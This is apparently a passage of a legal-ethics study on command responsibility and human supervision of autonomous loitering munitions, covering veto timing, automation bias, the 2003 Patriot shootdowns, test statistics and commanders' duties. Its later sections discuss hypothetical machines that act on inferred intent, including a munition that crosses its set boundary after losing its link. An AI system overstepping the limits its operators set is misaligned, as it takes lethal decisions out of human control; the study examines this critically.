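A commander has to supervise whatever he sends out, whether or not a court would call it his subordinate. With a patrol, he relies on soldiers who can look at a combine harvester themselves and radio back when something seems wrong. With a loitering munition, he relies on settings chosen before launch and, as long as the radio link holds, on a person watching a screen. A court deciding whether he took feasible precautions has to know what each kind of supervision could have achieved.

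### Before the mission

Soldiers come to a briefing after months of training, including in the law of armed conflict, and the commander adds the orders for the day. The US Army lawyer Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, lists the usual controls: rules on when to open fire, limits on area and time, places that nobody may attack, and a requirement that a more senior officer approve attacks likely to harm many civilians.

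Most of the ways a commander supervises soldiers have an equivalent for a weapon. Miller imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. Tanks travel on main roads, which run into towns. The commander could confine the weapon to a stretch of road far from any town, launch it when few civilians drive, and block civilian traffic. Nearer the town, she might add no-fire areas around hospitals and churches. If that still leaves too much risk, she needs a human supervising the strikes. Miller treats limits on area and time as the minimum for any autonomous weapon. He also expects commanders to know from testing what the weapon does reliably, so testing takes the place of training.

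A limit in a weapon's software can be firmer than an order to a platoon. Soldiers sometimes cross a boundary because they misread a map or are chasing someone, while a munition with a working boundary setting turns back. But the setting works only if the munition's position data is accurate, and it covers only the dangers someone anticipated.

Commanders also tell soldiers the purpose of their orders. In military doctrine, the commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends (it has nothing to do with criminal intent). Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, see a parallel with machines. A Marine officer tells her platoon what to achieve and lets it choose the method within limits. The user of an autonomous system likewise knows its task but not necessarily how it will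 carry out that task within its own limits.

Soldiers who know the purpose of an order can tell when it has stopped making sense. Suppose a commander orders a sergeant to destroy armoured vehicles near some farmers because the vehicles threaten a bridge that the brigade will cross at noon. At eleven, the sergeant hears on the radio that the brigade has crossed elsewhere. He can see that the attack has lost much of its point, and he can ask before firing. An autonomous munition would keep searching for tracks and hot engines, because its settings include nothing about the bridge.

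Before leaving, soldiers may repeat the plan to their commander in a "back-brief", which shows him what they have misunderstood. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, imagine a robotic vehicle that does the same by confirming its route and constraints. This would expose a mistyped boundary, but not the commander's mistaken belief that nobody is farming there today, which a sergeant who drove past that morning could correct.

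### During the mission

Once the patrol is out, much of the supervision depends on what the soldiers report to their commander. The sergeant can report what he sees without being asked, and he may notice a troubling detail that nobody told him to look for, such as a man in a straw hat climbing down from the supposed tank. The munition sends telemetry, which includes its position, battery level, video and perhaps a score for how closely an object matches the target profile. It raises an alert when a value crosses a threshold that somebody chose earlier. If the harvester scores as a near-perfect match, the supervisor gets no warning that the identification may be wrong.

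In 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the response, didn't believe the report and correctly treated it as a false alarm (Coco, 2023, *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*).

Soldiers can also refuse orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute denies the defence of superior orders to anyone who obeys a manifestly unlawful order, so a soldier ordered to shoot farmers has both a legal and a moral reason to refuse. A commander who wants the farmers dead therefore needs at least one willing soldier, whereas with a munition he needs only the right settings. Engineers can build in a list of forbidden targets, but that list records an earlier human decision, and someone with access may be able to delete it. Refusal is not a dependable safeguard either, since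 the soldiers whose massacres gave rise to command responsibility could have refused and didn't. Soldiers may also shoot prisoners out of revenge, which a munition won't do.

Weapons have other advantages for a supervisor. A munition can record every position, image and classification for investigators to use later, whereas soldiers forget things and sometimes lie. A weapon may also stop faster, because an abort command can take effect almost at once, while a sergeant has to make himself heard over gunfire. According to Coco, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system can abort an attack even after the missile has launched.

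### When communications fail

A patrol that loses its radio still knows the law and the purpose of its mission. Its sergeant can carry on, wait or withdraw, depending on what he finds.

Somebody has to decide before launch what a supervised munition will do if jamming cuts it off, and Miller thinks commanders should be able to set this. If the mission would be lawful without supervision, the commander may let the weapon continue. If only human supervision makes the mission lawful, she must set the weapon to stop attacking when the link fails. If the weapon has neither such a setting nor protection against jamming, she should plan as if nobody were supervising it.

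An enemy can jam the link to disable a weapon that is set to stop when it loses contact, or to remove the human check from one that is set to continue. The commander in the farmland example should therefore ask before launch whether he would send the munition with no link. If he wouldn't, his supervision is a condition of the attack.

### When a veto is real

Suppose the link holds, and the munition will strike unless its supervisor stops it. Twenty seconds pass between the alert and the impact. The abort command needs one second to arrive, and in the last three seconds of the dive the munition can no longer pull away. That leaves sixteen seconds. The supervisor needs two seconds to notice the alert, four to find the object on the video, and six to compare it with the map and decide, which makes twelve. He has a real veto, with four seconds to spare. If the munition flew lower and struck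 ten seconds after the alert, he would have the same button and no veto. (These figures are invented, but anyone who fields such a weapon can measure the real ones.)

If he now supervises ten munitions, and each raises an alert every five minutes on average, he gets an alert every thirty seconds. He can judge only one at a time, and a new alert can wait at most four seconds, so any that arrives during the first eight seconds of a judgement comes too late. If alerts arrive at random, the next one comes on average thirty seconds after those eight seconds end. For about eight seconds in every thirty-eight, therefore, he cannot review a new alert in time, and roughly one strike in five goes ahead without a human judgement. With two munitions, the figure is about one in twenty.

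Assuming random arrival is generous, because ten munitions over the same fields may well find the same column of vehicles within seconds of each other. The supervisor can then judge one or two strikes at most. In a swarm, where many machines coordinate their movements, he may be able to do little more than stop the whole group or shrink the area it operates in.

When a supervisor is overloaded, he misses some alerts. Those targets are not struck if each munition needs his approval, but they are struck without his review if each munition strikes unless he objects.

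A lieutenant can command thirty soldiers while seeing few of their shots because each soldier judges his own target before firing. But the supervisor of ten autonomous munitions is the only person who can judge any of their targets.

Time alone doesn't make a veto real, because the supervisor also has to know something that the machine doesn't. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much he contributes. Let Y be the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, and X the human's decision to engage or abort. The human's share of responsibility for the outcome, in a purely causal sense, is

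H(X|Y) / H(X)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The denominator expresses how uncertain an outsider would be about the human's decision. The numerator expresses how uncertain the outsider would remain after learning the machine's classification. If the supervisor always follows the machine, its classification reveals his decision and his share is zero. If his decisions are unrelated to the classification, his share is one.

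In the numerical example, one object in five is a genuine target. When the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, his share is close to zero. The model assumes a rational supervisor who knows how good the machine is and defers to it because deferring is usually right, so the result doesn't depend on laziness or stress. The model also gives the supervisor his own source of information, so one who sees only the munition's video would presumably contribute less.

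The veto can still be useful despite a low average share, because the supervisor might save the one harvester driver. To do that, he needs a second view of the field, such as from another drone or a soldier on a hill, and superiors who won't hold an unnecessary abort against him.

### Trusting the machine too much

A supervisor with time and information may still accept a wrong classification. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Complacency is a related fault in which people watch a machine less carefully because they assume it is working. Either can lead someone to act on a false alert or to miss a danger because no alert came.

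The most direct recent evidence on future officers is fairly encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Military Academy cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain these differences, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

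Of the cadets invited, 45% volunteered, earning a tiny course bonus for a survey that took a median of twelve minutes. None had spent months watching the same system perform accurately. Coco, reviewing earlier research, reports that a long run of accuracy gives operators a false sense of security, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more errors of this kind when machines were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied. So as a weapon improves, its supervisor may become worse at catching its remaining mistakes. Coco lists other causes, including having little to do, watching several machines at once, the stress of combat, and reluctance in a strict hierarchy to contradict an expensive system.

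*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments from 2024 in which participants in simulations identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, and it cut their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so bad advice to kill may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

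In an older experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants were asked to pick a terrorist out of a group. Half of them got no AI advice, and none of that half chose person C. The other half were told that an AI had chosen C, and 35% of them agreed. Coco also describes aviation studies from the 1990s, in which people helped by a machine did better than people without help while the machine worked, but worse when it made a mistake. Some pilots trusted a system for detecting engine fires even though they knew it could fail.

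These studies show that assigning a person to supervise a machine doesn't by itself provide an independent check. Because they used simulations, they can't show how often a supervisor would miss a real error in combat.

Training people to distrust machines is also risky, because they may reject correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

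### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an identification request and got no reply, almost certainly because the Tornado's transponder had failed without its crew knowing. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

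The crew had enough time to veto the engagement, but they lacked reasons to doubt the display. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on general threats rather than false alarms. Programmers had set very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, covering models from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see what was flying across the wider area. They also lacked one of the sets of identification codes that coalition aircraft used.

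Two days later a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews, and UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reported that the pilot fired a missile at the Patriot to protect himself. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time more people were involved in the decision. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a second battery also concluded that a hostile missile was approaching. Because the two batteries' reports seemed to confirm each other, the operators and the command centre grew more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Both reports were wrong, and the extra supervisors did not catch the error.

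DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the soldiers who fired at the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. After the F/A-18 inquiry, a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. The British inquiry made twelve recommendations, and the senior officer who reviewed it added others, including a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure.

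Most of the Patriot faults in the British summary concern decisions made above the crew's level: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, and the deployment of a battery without its communications equipment. The summary names no commander as responsible, and none could have been held liable under command responsibility, because the doctrine requires a crime by subordinates and the crew made an honest mistake.

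Similar errors still happen. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### How overtrust affects guilt

Coco asks what would have happened to the Patriot crew if the aircraft had been civilian. Under the Rome Statute, an operator who believes a false classification is like the patrol that honestly mistakes the harvester for an armoured vehicle. His mistake of fact has to be honest but not reasonable, although a court may doubt the honesty of a belief that no sensible person would hold. Automation bias therefore tends to protect the operator. He loses that protection if he recognises the machine's error and deliberately lets the strike proceed, because he then intends the attack on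 civilians.

A prosecutor might argue that a careless operator was wilfully blind, meaning he realised the target was probably civilian and avoided checking so that he could deny knowing. The lawyer Tim McFarland has proposed reading the Statute's knowledge requirement to include wilful blindness. Coco points out that no International Criminal Court case law has endorsed this reading, and that the operator might still have lacked the intent to attack civilians.

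The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians. That standard would cover an operator who foresaw that the machine might be wrong and let it strike anyway, but not one who never thought about it. Perversely, if two supervisors are supervising the munition when it dives at the harvester, the attentive one who suppressed a doubt may be guilty, while the complacent one who had stopped looking is not. A negligence standard, which some national laws might adopt, could cover both because it depends on what a reasonable operator would have noticed.

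If a complacent operator has committed no crime, his commander isn't liable under Article 28 of the Rome Statute either, even if the commander put one tired sergeant in charge of ten munitions.

Coco suggests requiring operators to explain why they approved a strike or let it proceed. Early research found that people who expect to account for their decisions show less automation bias, although later findings are mixed. Nobody can write out reasons in sixteen seconds, so operators of fast weapons would have to explain their decisions afterwards, when hindsight may influence their accounts. Punishing operators more readily also carries the risk that designers will keep a human in the system who can't realistically prevent its failures but takes the blame for them. Douer and Meyer use the phrase "moral crumple zones" for this risk. A negligence rule would be fair only to supervisors who had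 a real veto.

### Control or command?

Campaigners and diplomats have long asked for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, without agreeing on what it means. Hepworth and colleagues identify elements common to the existing definitions. Operators need training, clear information, and both the means and the time to intervene. The weapon has to be predictable and well tested, and a system of accountability has to cover its whole life. The supervisor of the ten munitions would fail this standard because he lacks the time to intervene.

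Miller defines the term more loosely, as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. He doesn't require a human decision on every strike, because officers don't control every trigger pull either. He asks whether the commander understands the weapon, can at least limit where and when it operates, and can investigate if it does something unexpected.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that constant supervision gives the enemy a radio link to attack and loses the speed that makes autonomy useful. Instead, the commander would state an intent and set limits, and the machine would decide how to achieve the intent, much as a junior officer does. Robert Bunker had earlier answered "yes and no" on whether machines can work with a commander's intent, orders, shared understanding and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues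 give a qualified yes to all four, though they agree that trust between commander and machine can't be mutual.

They support this with a fictional story in which a robotic vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital while his unit is still fighting. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only detour that stays under cover adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report, but its message doesn't get through. It works out that the commander wants the casualty alive and hidden, takes the detour, and receives the commander's approval partway through.

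The story makes the proposal clear, but it isn't evidence that a real machine would infer the purpose correctly, because its writers chose that outcome. They warn elsewhere that people may misread such machines, for example by seeing loyalty in a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant only because of a quirk in its programming.

The vehicle is also carrying a patient. Suppose the munition over the farmland loses its link, finds no armoured vehicles inside its boundary, and detects a strong match 300 metres outside it. If it had the vehicle's discretion, it might conclude that the commander would want the target destroyed, and cross the boundary. A sergeant might do the same, but he could look for farmers first, and he would answer for what he did. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach places accountability with the whole military unit, within its established rules.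 But criminal courts convict individuals, and a commander who let a weapon relax its own limits could say he never authorised a strike beyond the boundary.

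## Can a commander foresee what a weapon will do?

A commander whose munition has killed a farmer may say that he couldn't have foreseen it. International courts have used two tests to judge that defence. Both presuppose a crime by a subordinate, but what the commander could have foreseen also matters outside command responsibility, because a court examining his precautions would want to know what he could have found out before the launch.

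### Reason to know, or a duty to find out

Sometimes a prosecutor can prove that the commander actually knew a crime was coming. Judges may infer this from circumstances such as how widespread the crimes were and where the commander was at the time, as long as no other inference is reasonable. Buchan and Tsagourias apply this rule to a weapon that reports each target before attacking it. If the report shows a civilian target and the attack goes ahead, a court can infer that the commander knew. That inference fails if the reports are incomplete or unintelligible, and it becomes doubtful if the strike follows the report almost instantly.

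If prosecutors cannot prove that a commander knew of crimes, the result may depend on the court. At the Yugoslavia tribunal, a commander was liable if he "had reason to know" of them. In 2001 the appeal judges in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia, held that this meant he had some information available to him that would have put him on notice. The information could be general, but a later judgment required it to be alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A commander who had received no warning was not criminally liable for failing to look for one.

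Article 28 of the Rome Statute uses the phrase "should have known", which seems to require more. The judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 read it as an active duty on commanders to find out what their troops are doing, even without a warning. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that negligence is enough under Article 28. The judges who convicted Bemba in 2016 didn't address this, so the duty to find out rests on a preliminary decision.

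Suppose testers reported that the loitering munition has trouble with tracked farm machinery. If the commander has a copy of the report in his files, he probably had reason to know of the danger. If the report is in a ministry archive and nobody mentioned it to him, he had no reason to know, but a prosecutor relying on Article 28 could ask why he never requested the test results.

A commander without technical training might have the report but not understand it. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, a court would have to decide whether a page of error statistics that would alarm an engineer also put an infantry officer on notice. The decision is easier under Article 28, because the officer has to get somebody to explain the page. Buchan and Tsagourias insist that lack of expertise is no excuse, citing the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations,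 which takes the same view. They expect commanders to learn what their weapons can and can't do, and to question the information the weapons give them. Questioning it also guards against automation bias.

They also expect commanders to keep up with new software. If a commander doesn't install an available upgrade that distinguishes civilian from military targets more accurately, he should have known the old version was more likely to go wrong. If he lets updates install automatically, he has to exclude any that might make the weapon worse at complying with the law. This is a lot to ask of a captain in the field, who rarely decides what software his army uses. The duty seems better suited to the senior officers and staff who do.

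Buchan and Tsagourias soften this by comparing the commander with a reasonable commander in his position. If he looked for information, assessed it reasonably and still reached the wrong conclusion, he isn't liable.

### Is it negligent to launch an unpredictable weapon?

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that nobody can expect a commander to know every situation a highly autonomous weapon might encounter, or every way it might process what its sensors detect. On its own, this concession would give officers an incentive to choose the least predictable weapon available. Buchan and Tsagourias avoid that result by looking at the decision to launch, arguing that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in an environment where he has no control over it, can't reliably predict how it will act, or hasn't tested it.

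That is a sensible rule for commanders, but it doesn't quite fit Article 28, which concerns knowledge of crimes rather than of risks. An officer who launches an untested munition should have known he was taking a risk, but whether he should have known a wrongful strike was coming depends on what a proper inquiry would have revealed. He should have known if a day of testing would have shown the munition diving at harvesters. But if the fault was so rare that a month of testing would have missed it, his failure to inquire didn't cause his ignorance.

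Crootof thinks any inquiry will miss some failures. She relies on "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. The reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle both happened in industries that took safety seriously. An autonomous weapon is also a complex system, and it has an enemy trying to sabotage it. She argues that such a weapon will eventually do something that amounts to a serious violation of international humanitarian law, even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She considers it unjust to convict anyone for that.

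Every commander knows that soldiers sometimes commit crimes. Crootof points out that if the mere possibility counted as notice, all commanders would always be on notice, and requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge would be pointless. The same objection applies to autonomous weapons, where a prosecutor might argue that the commander had notice because he knew the weapon could surprise him.

She also opposes making negligence a war crime as a solution. Lethal accidents happen constantly in war, so in her view almost every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would either bring no cases or seem to choose defendants for political reasons. She doubts that such a rule could stay limited to autonomous weapons, because it is hard to explain why carelessness with them should be criminal when equally deadly carelessness with artillery is not.

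The comparison with artillery is a good reason to be wary of a special rule, but the argument from injustice applies to fewer cases than it first seems. Crootof accepts that someone who recklessly sends a weapon into a city when it can't distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones can be prosecuted. Buchan and Tsagourias would acquit a commander who made proper checks and judged the results reasonably. They disagree with her mainly about an officer who launched the munition without checking anything and never thought about the risk. Convicting him would punish him for skipping checks he could have made. Luck would still play a part, since he would probably face no charge if the munition happened to hit a tank. But luck affects many crimes in this way, and he can't fairly claim he did nothing wrong. Military discipline may be a better way to deal with him than a war crimes trial.

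### Soldiers under strain

Commanders have never been able to fully predict what their soldiers will do. Soldiers who are frightened, angry or exhausted do things they wouldn't do in training, and a unit can develop habits that its officers don't notice or don't want to see.

Between August and October 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, as Harben reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). The survey included questions about battlefield ethics for the first time. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to Wood's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (2007). The campaign group Human Rights First highlighted that 17% of the soldiers and 17% of the Marines agreed that all noncombatants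 should be treated as insurgents.

These are attitudes, which are a poor guide to behaviour, but the survey also asked about conduct. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that about 37% of the soldiers said they had insulted or cursed noncombatants to their faces, 13% said they had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily, and 6% said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily. 11% said that members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Only 44% said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

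The Pentagon's summary put mistreatment and needless damage together at about 10% of soldiers and Marines, which is lower than the soldiers' figure for property damage alone. The Pentagon may have adjusted the raw answers. Major General Gale Pollock, then the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that the troops who had hostile thoughts about civilians did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with either set of figures. The true rates of mistreatment and damage may also be higher, because respondents had to admit their own misconduct. None of these questions covered whether a soldier had himself killed a civilian, so the survey can't supply a rate of unlawful killings to compare with a weapon's failure rate.

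The misconduct followed a pattern, which is the most useful finding for a commander. Harben noted that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat exposure or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Warner and colleagues later studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers and found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct best. Once they took combat into account, post-traumatic stress disorder was no longer a significant predictor. A commander can therefore identify units at greater risk by how much combat they have seen, even though he can't tell which soldier will mistreat someone.

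A commander may also be able to reduce misconduct among his soldiers. Warner and colleagues studied a brigade that held training sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, in which leaders showed soldiers clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what the characters should have done. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. These changes are large, though the study compared two samples from the brigade at different times, so a quieter period in the war could explain part of the improvement. The training may also have made soldiers more reluctant to admit misconduct.

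The training also taught leaders to look for warning signs, including cursing at villagers, destroying property for no reason and killing animals. Soldiers often show signs of strain before they do something terrible, but a munition with a hidden software fault may give no warning before it dives at the harvester.

### Surroundings, deception and opaque models

Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, separates predictability from reliability. A system is reliable if it performs its task without failure under stated conditions for a stated period. It is predictable to the extent that people can anticipate its effects precisely and consistently. A munition that finds the tank in 99 of 100 range tests is reliable under those conditions, but its users may not know what it will do when it flies over a harvester.

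Unfamiliar surroundings cause much of the difficulty in predicting what a weapon will do. Greipl contrasts a chessboard, where a system can observe everything and only a limited number of things can happen, with a battlefield, which keeps changing and is partly hidden from view. Designers can rarely anticipate every situation a system will encounter there. A sergeant who has never seen a harvester on tracks can still work out what it is from the cut wheat behind it and the trailer alongside. A trained model relies only on its training examples, which may not cover the case.

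Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, trace unpredictable outcomes to the ability of AI systems to learn and adapt from experience. Zamani adds two ordinary causes, misread sensor data and technical malfunction. These deserve as much attention as learning, because they also affect weapons that do not learn after they leave the factory. A munition with fixed rules can still strike the wrong target if dirt on its lens makes a wheeled vehicle look like a tracked one.

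Enemies can deliberately add to these problems. If they learn that the target profile relies on heat and tracks, they can cool a tank under wet tarpaulins, or put a heater inside a wooden decoy and leave it beside a farmhouse. Soldiers fall for decoys too, but after wasting a missile on one, they will look harder at the next and warn other units. Munitions with a frozen model will attack every copy of that decoy until someone changes their software.

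Opaque models make a weapon's behavior harder to foresee. Greipl defines explainability as the degree to which a given person can understand a given system, so it depends on the person as well as the machine. With fixed rules, a reviewer can read the target profile, and one who knows farm machinery might notice that it also describes a combine harvester. A large trained model contains millions of numbers and no such description. Its designers can observe what it does with a given image without being able to say why.

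Suppose that nearly all the training images of armoured vehicles showed them raising dust, while the images of civilian vehicles came from paved roads. The model may then treat dust as a sign of a tank. The engineers test the munition in April on wet ground, where neither tanks nor tractors raise much dust, and it does well because the model also uses shape and heat. In August a harvester crosses a dry field in a cloud of dust and chaff, and the model may classify it as a tank. Nobody could have found this fault by reading the software, but tests in August conditions might well have exposed it.

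(The example is invented. Armed forces publish little about how their own weapons fail, which is itself an obstacle for anyone trying to judge what a commander should have known.)

### What 300 clean tests prove

Testing gives the commander numbers, but he has to know what they mean. Suppose that engineers fly the munition past 300 civilian vehicles, one at a time, and it never strikes. Let p be the true chance of a wrongful strike on each pass. If the passes are independent, the chance that all 300 go well is

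(1 − p)^300

If p were 1%, this would be about 4.9%. A munition that wrongly strikes one civilian vehicle in every hundred, or more, would therefore get through the whole test less than one time in twenty. Statisticians express this by saying that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. There is a convenient shortcut for tests with no failures, which is to divide three by the number of trials. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

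A 1% bound still allows a substantial risk. If the munition passes over twenty civilian vehicles before it finds a tank, and has a 1% chance of striking each, the chance that it hits at least one is about 18%. The real failure rate may be far lower, but the engineers can't establish that from 300 clean passes. They would need 3,000 clean passes to lower the bound to one in a thousand, and 30,000 to lower it to one in ten thousand. One wrongful strike in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

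The calculation also depends on what counts as a trial. If the engineers fly the munition 300 times over a range containing only tanks, it has no opportunity to strike a civilian vehicle, and the clean record says nothing about farmers. If they fly it past ten vehicles thirty times each on the same afternoon, they have something closer to ten independent trials than 300. The bound for ten clean trials is about 26%. (The shortcut would give 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

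Above all, the bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose that one in ten of the civilian vehicles under the munition's flight path in August is a harvester in a cloud of dust, and that the engineers tested none of these. Their 300 clean passes then support a bound of 1% only for the other nine-tenths, and at worst the munition would strike every harvester. The overall failure rate could be almost 11%, despite a perfect test record. A software update causes a similar problem, since the engineers tested the old version. A weapon that learns in the field may also drift away from its test results, even without an update.

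Armies don't test a sergeant on 300 encounters with farm vehicles before they trust him with a missile, because commanders already know a great deal about how people see. The sergeant grew up looking at vehicles, and his mistakes are usually ones that other people can imagine making. Nobody is that familiar with a new model, so a munition needs tests to provide the knowledge that common experience provides about soldiers.

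### Ten copies of the same mistake

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Ten soldiers might each watch a different farm, with the same make of harvester on every farm. If each soldier independently has a 1% chance of mistaking the harvester for a tank and firing at it, the chance that at least one fires is nearly 10%, but the chance that all ten do is practically zero.

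Ten munitions running the same model would all respond to the harvesters in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that this make of harvester matches the model's pattern for a tank, there is a 1% chance that all ten munitions each strike a harvester. The chance of any wrongful strike is about ten times lower than with the soldiers, but the average number of wrongful strikes is the same, one for every ten missions of this kind.

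Real weapons and soldiers fall between these extremes. Munitions detect their targets from different angles, in different light and with sensors in different condition, so they won't always fail together. Soldiers make more varied mistakes because they differ in eyesight, experience and temper, but they share briefings, officers and habits. If an intelligence officer tells the whole company that the enemy is hiding tanks under harvester bodies, several soldiers may fire for the same reason. A company whose members cover for each other can also commit the same crime repeatedly.

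A soldier who asks another whether something is really a tank gets a partly independent opinion. A commander learns very little from a second munition that runs the same model as the first, because whatever misled one will probably mislead the other. In 2003, two Patriot batteries made reports that seemed to confirm each other, and both were wrong. Shared software also helps an enemy, since a decoy that works against one munition will work against the rest.

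Uniformity gives autonomous munitions one advantage over soldiers. If a test exposes a fault in one munition, engineers can fix all of them with a single correction, which is impossible with a thousand soldiers. For the same reason, a commander can learn far more about his other munitions from a first wrongful strike than he can about the rest of a platoon from one soldier's mistake.

### The overall pattern and the single strike

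British military doctrine in 2017 claimed that an autonomous aircraft's overall activity would be predictable, though its "individual actions may not be." Game-playing software can be similar. Greipl recounts how DeepMind's programs beat two champions at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, partly with moves that experts called "alien". A spectator could have predicted that the program would win without being able to predict its next move. Greipl uses the example to argue that unpredictable behaviour isn't always a defect, since a system may do better than people by doing what they wouldn't. However, an unexpected move that fails in Go does no harm beyond losing the game.

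The law doesn't require commanders to predict individual strikes. Artillery officers can't say where each shell will land, but they know roughly how widely the shells scatter and can use that to decide whether to fire near a village. Similarly, Buchan and Tsagourias say that commanders don't have to test every aspect of an autonomous weapon or predict everything it will do, but must understand it well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law and that they can intervene if necessary.

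The commander therefore needs to know the pattern for the attack he is planning. To apply the rule against excessive harm, he needs a rough idea of how likely the munition is to strike a harvester in these fields on this afternoon, though not which one. He can't get that from a failure rate averaged over many countries and seasons. The scatter of artillery shells depends on a few things that gunners can measure, such as range and wind, but the munition's failure rate may depend on dust, crops or a make of vehicle that nobody thought to record. A good average is therefore much weaker evidence for the munition than for shells.

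Article 28 would require a commander to have grounds to think that his soldiers are about to commit crimes. The case law doesn't demand knowledge of a specific crime, so a colonel who hears that one of his companies has been burning villages doesn't need to know which village is next. But a 1% chance of a wrongful strike hardly gives a commander such grounds. Even if a court treated the munition as a subordinate, it would struggle to convict him on that figure alone. He could still have broken the rules on precautions by accepting a risk that he could easily have reduced.

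In the farmland example, the commander can learn what he most needs to know without engineering knowledge. He can see that it is harvest time, and he can ask whether anyone has tested the munition against combine harvesters in dry fields. If the answer is no, or nobody can tell him, he can send the patrol instead or require a person's approval before the munition strikes.

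## What can a commander do after a wrongful strike?

Suppose the commander launched the munition anyway, and it burned a harvester and killed the driver. It's possible that no one committed a crime. But the army probably has more munitions of the same kind, and the harvest isn't over, so what the commander does next still matters.

If soldiers had committed a crime, Article 28 of the Rome Statute would give their commander three duties. He must prevent crimes that are about to happen or under way, repress them while they continue and after they end, and submit the matter to authorities who can investigate and prosecute. As Spadaro points out, the judges who tried Bemba treated these duties as distinct, so failing in any one of them can make a commander liable. A commander with disciplinary power must use it, and one without it must propose a sanction to someone who has it or send the case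 to the judicial authorities.

A colonel who hears that his company plans to burn a village has to stop it. If he arrives when half the village is on fire, he has to stop the soldiers from burning the rest and then make sure that somebody investigates. If he ignores the warning, he can't make up for it by holding a court martial the next week.

Article 28 requires a commander to take "necessary and reasonable measures", but those measures don't have to succeed. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that a measure is necessary if it is an appropriate way to perform the duty, and reasonable if it is within the commander's effective control.

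### The Bemba appeal

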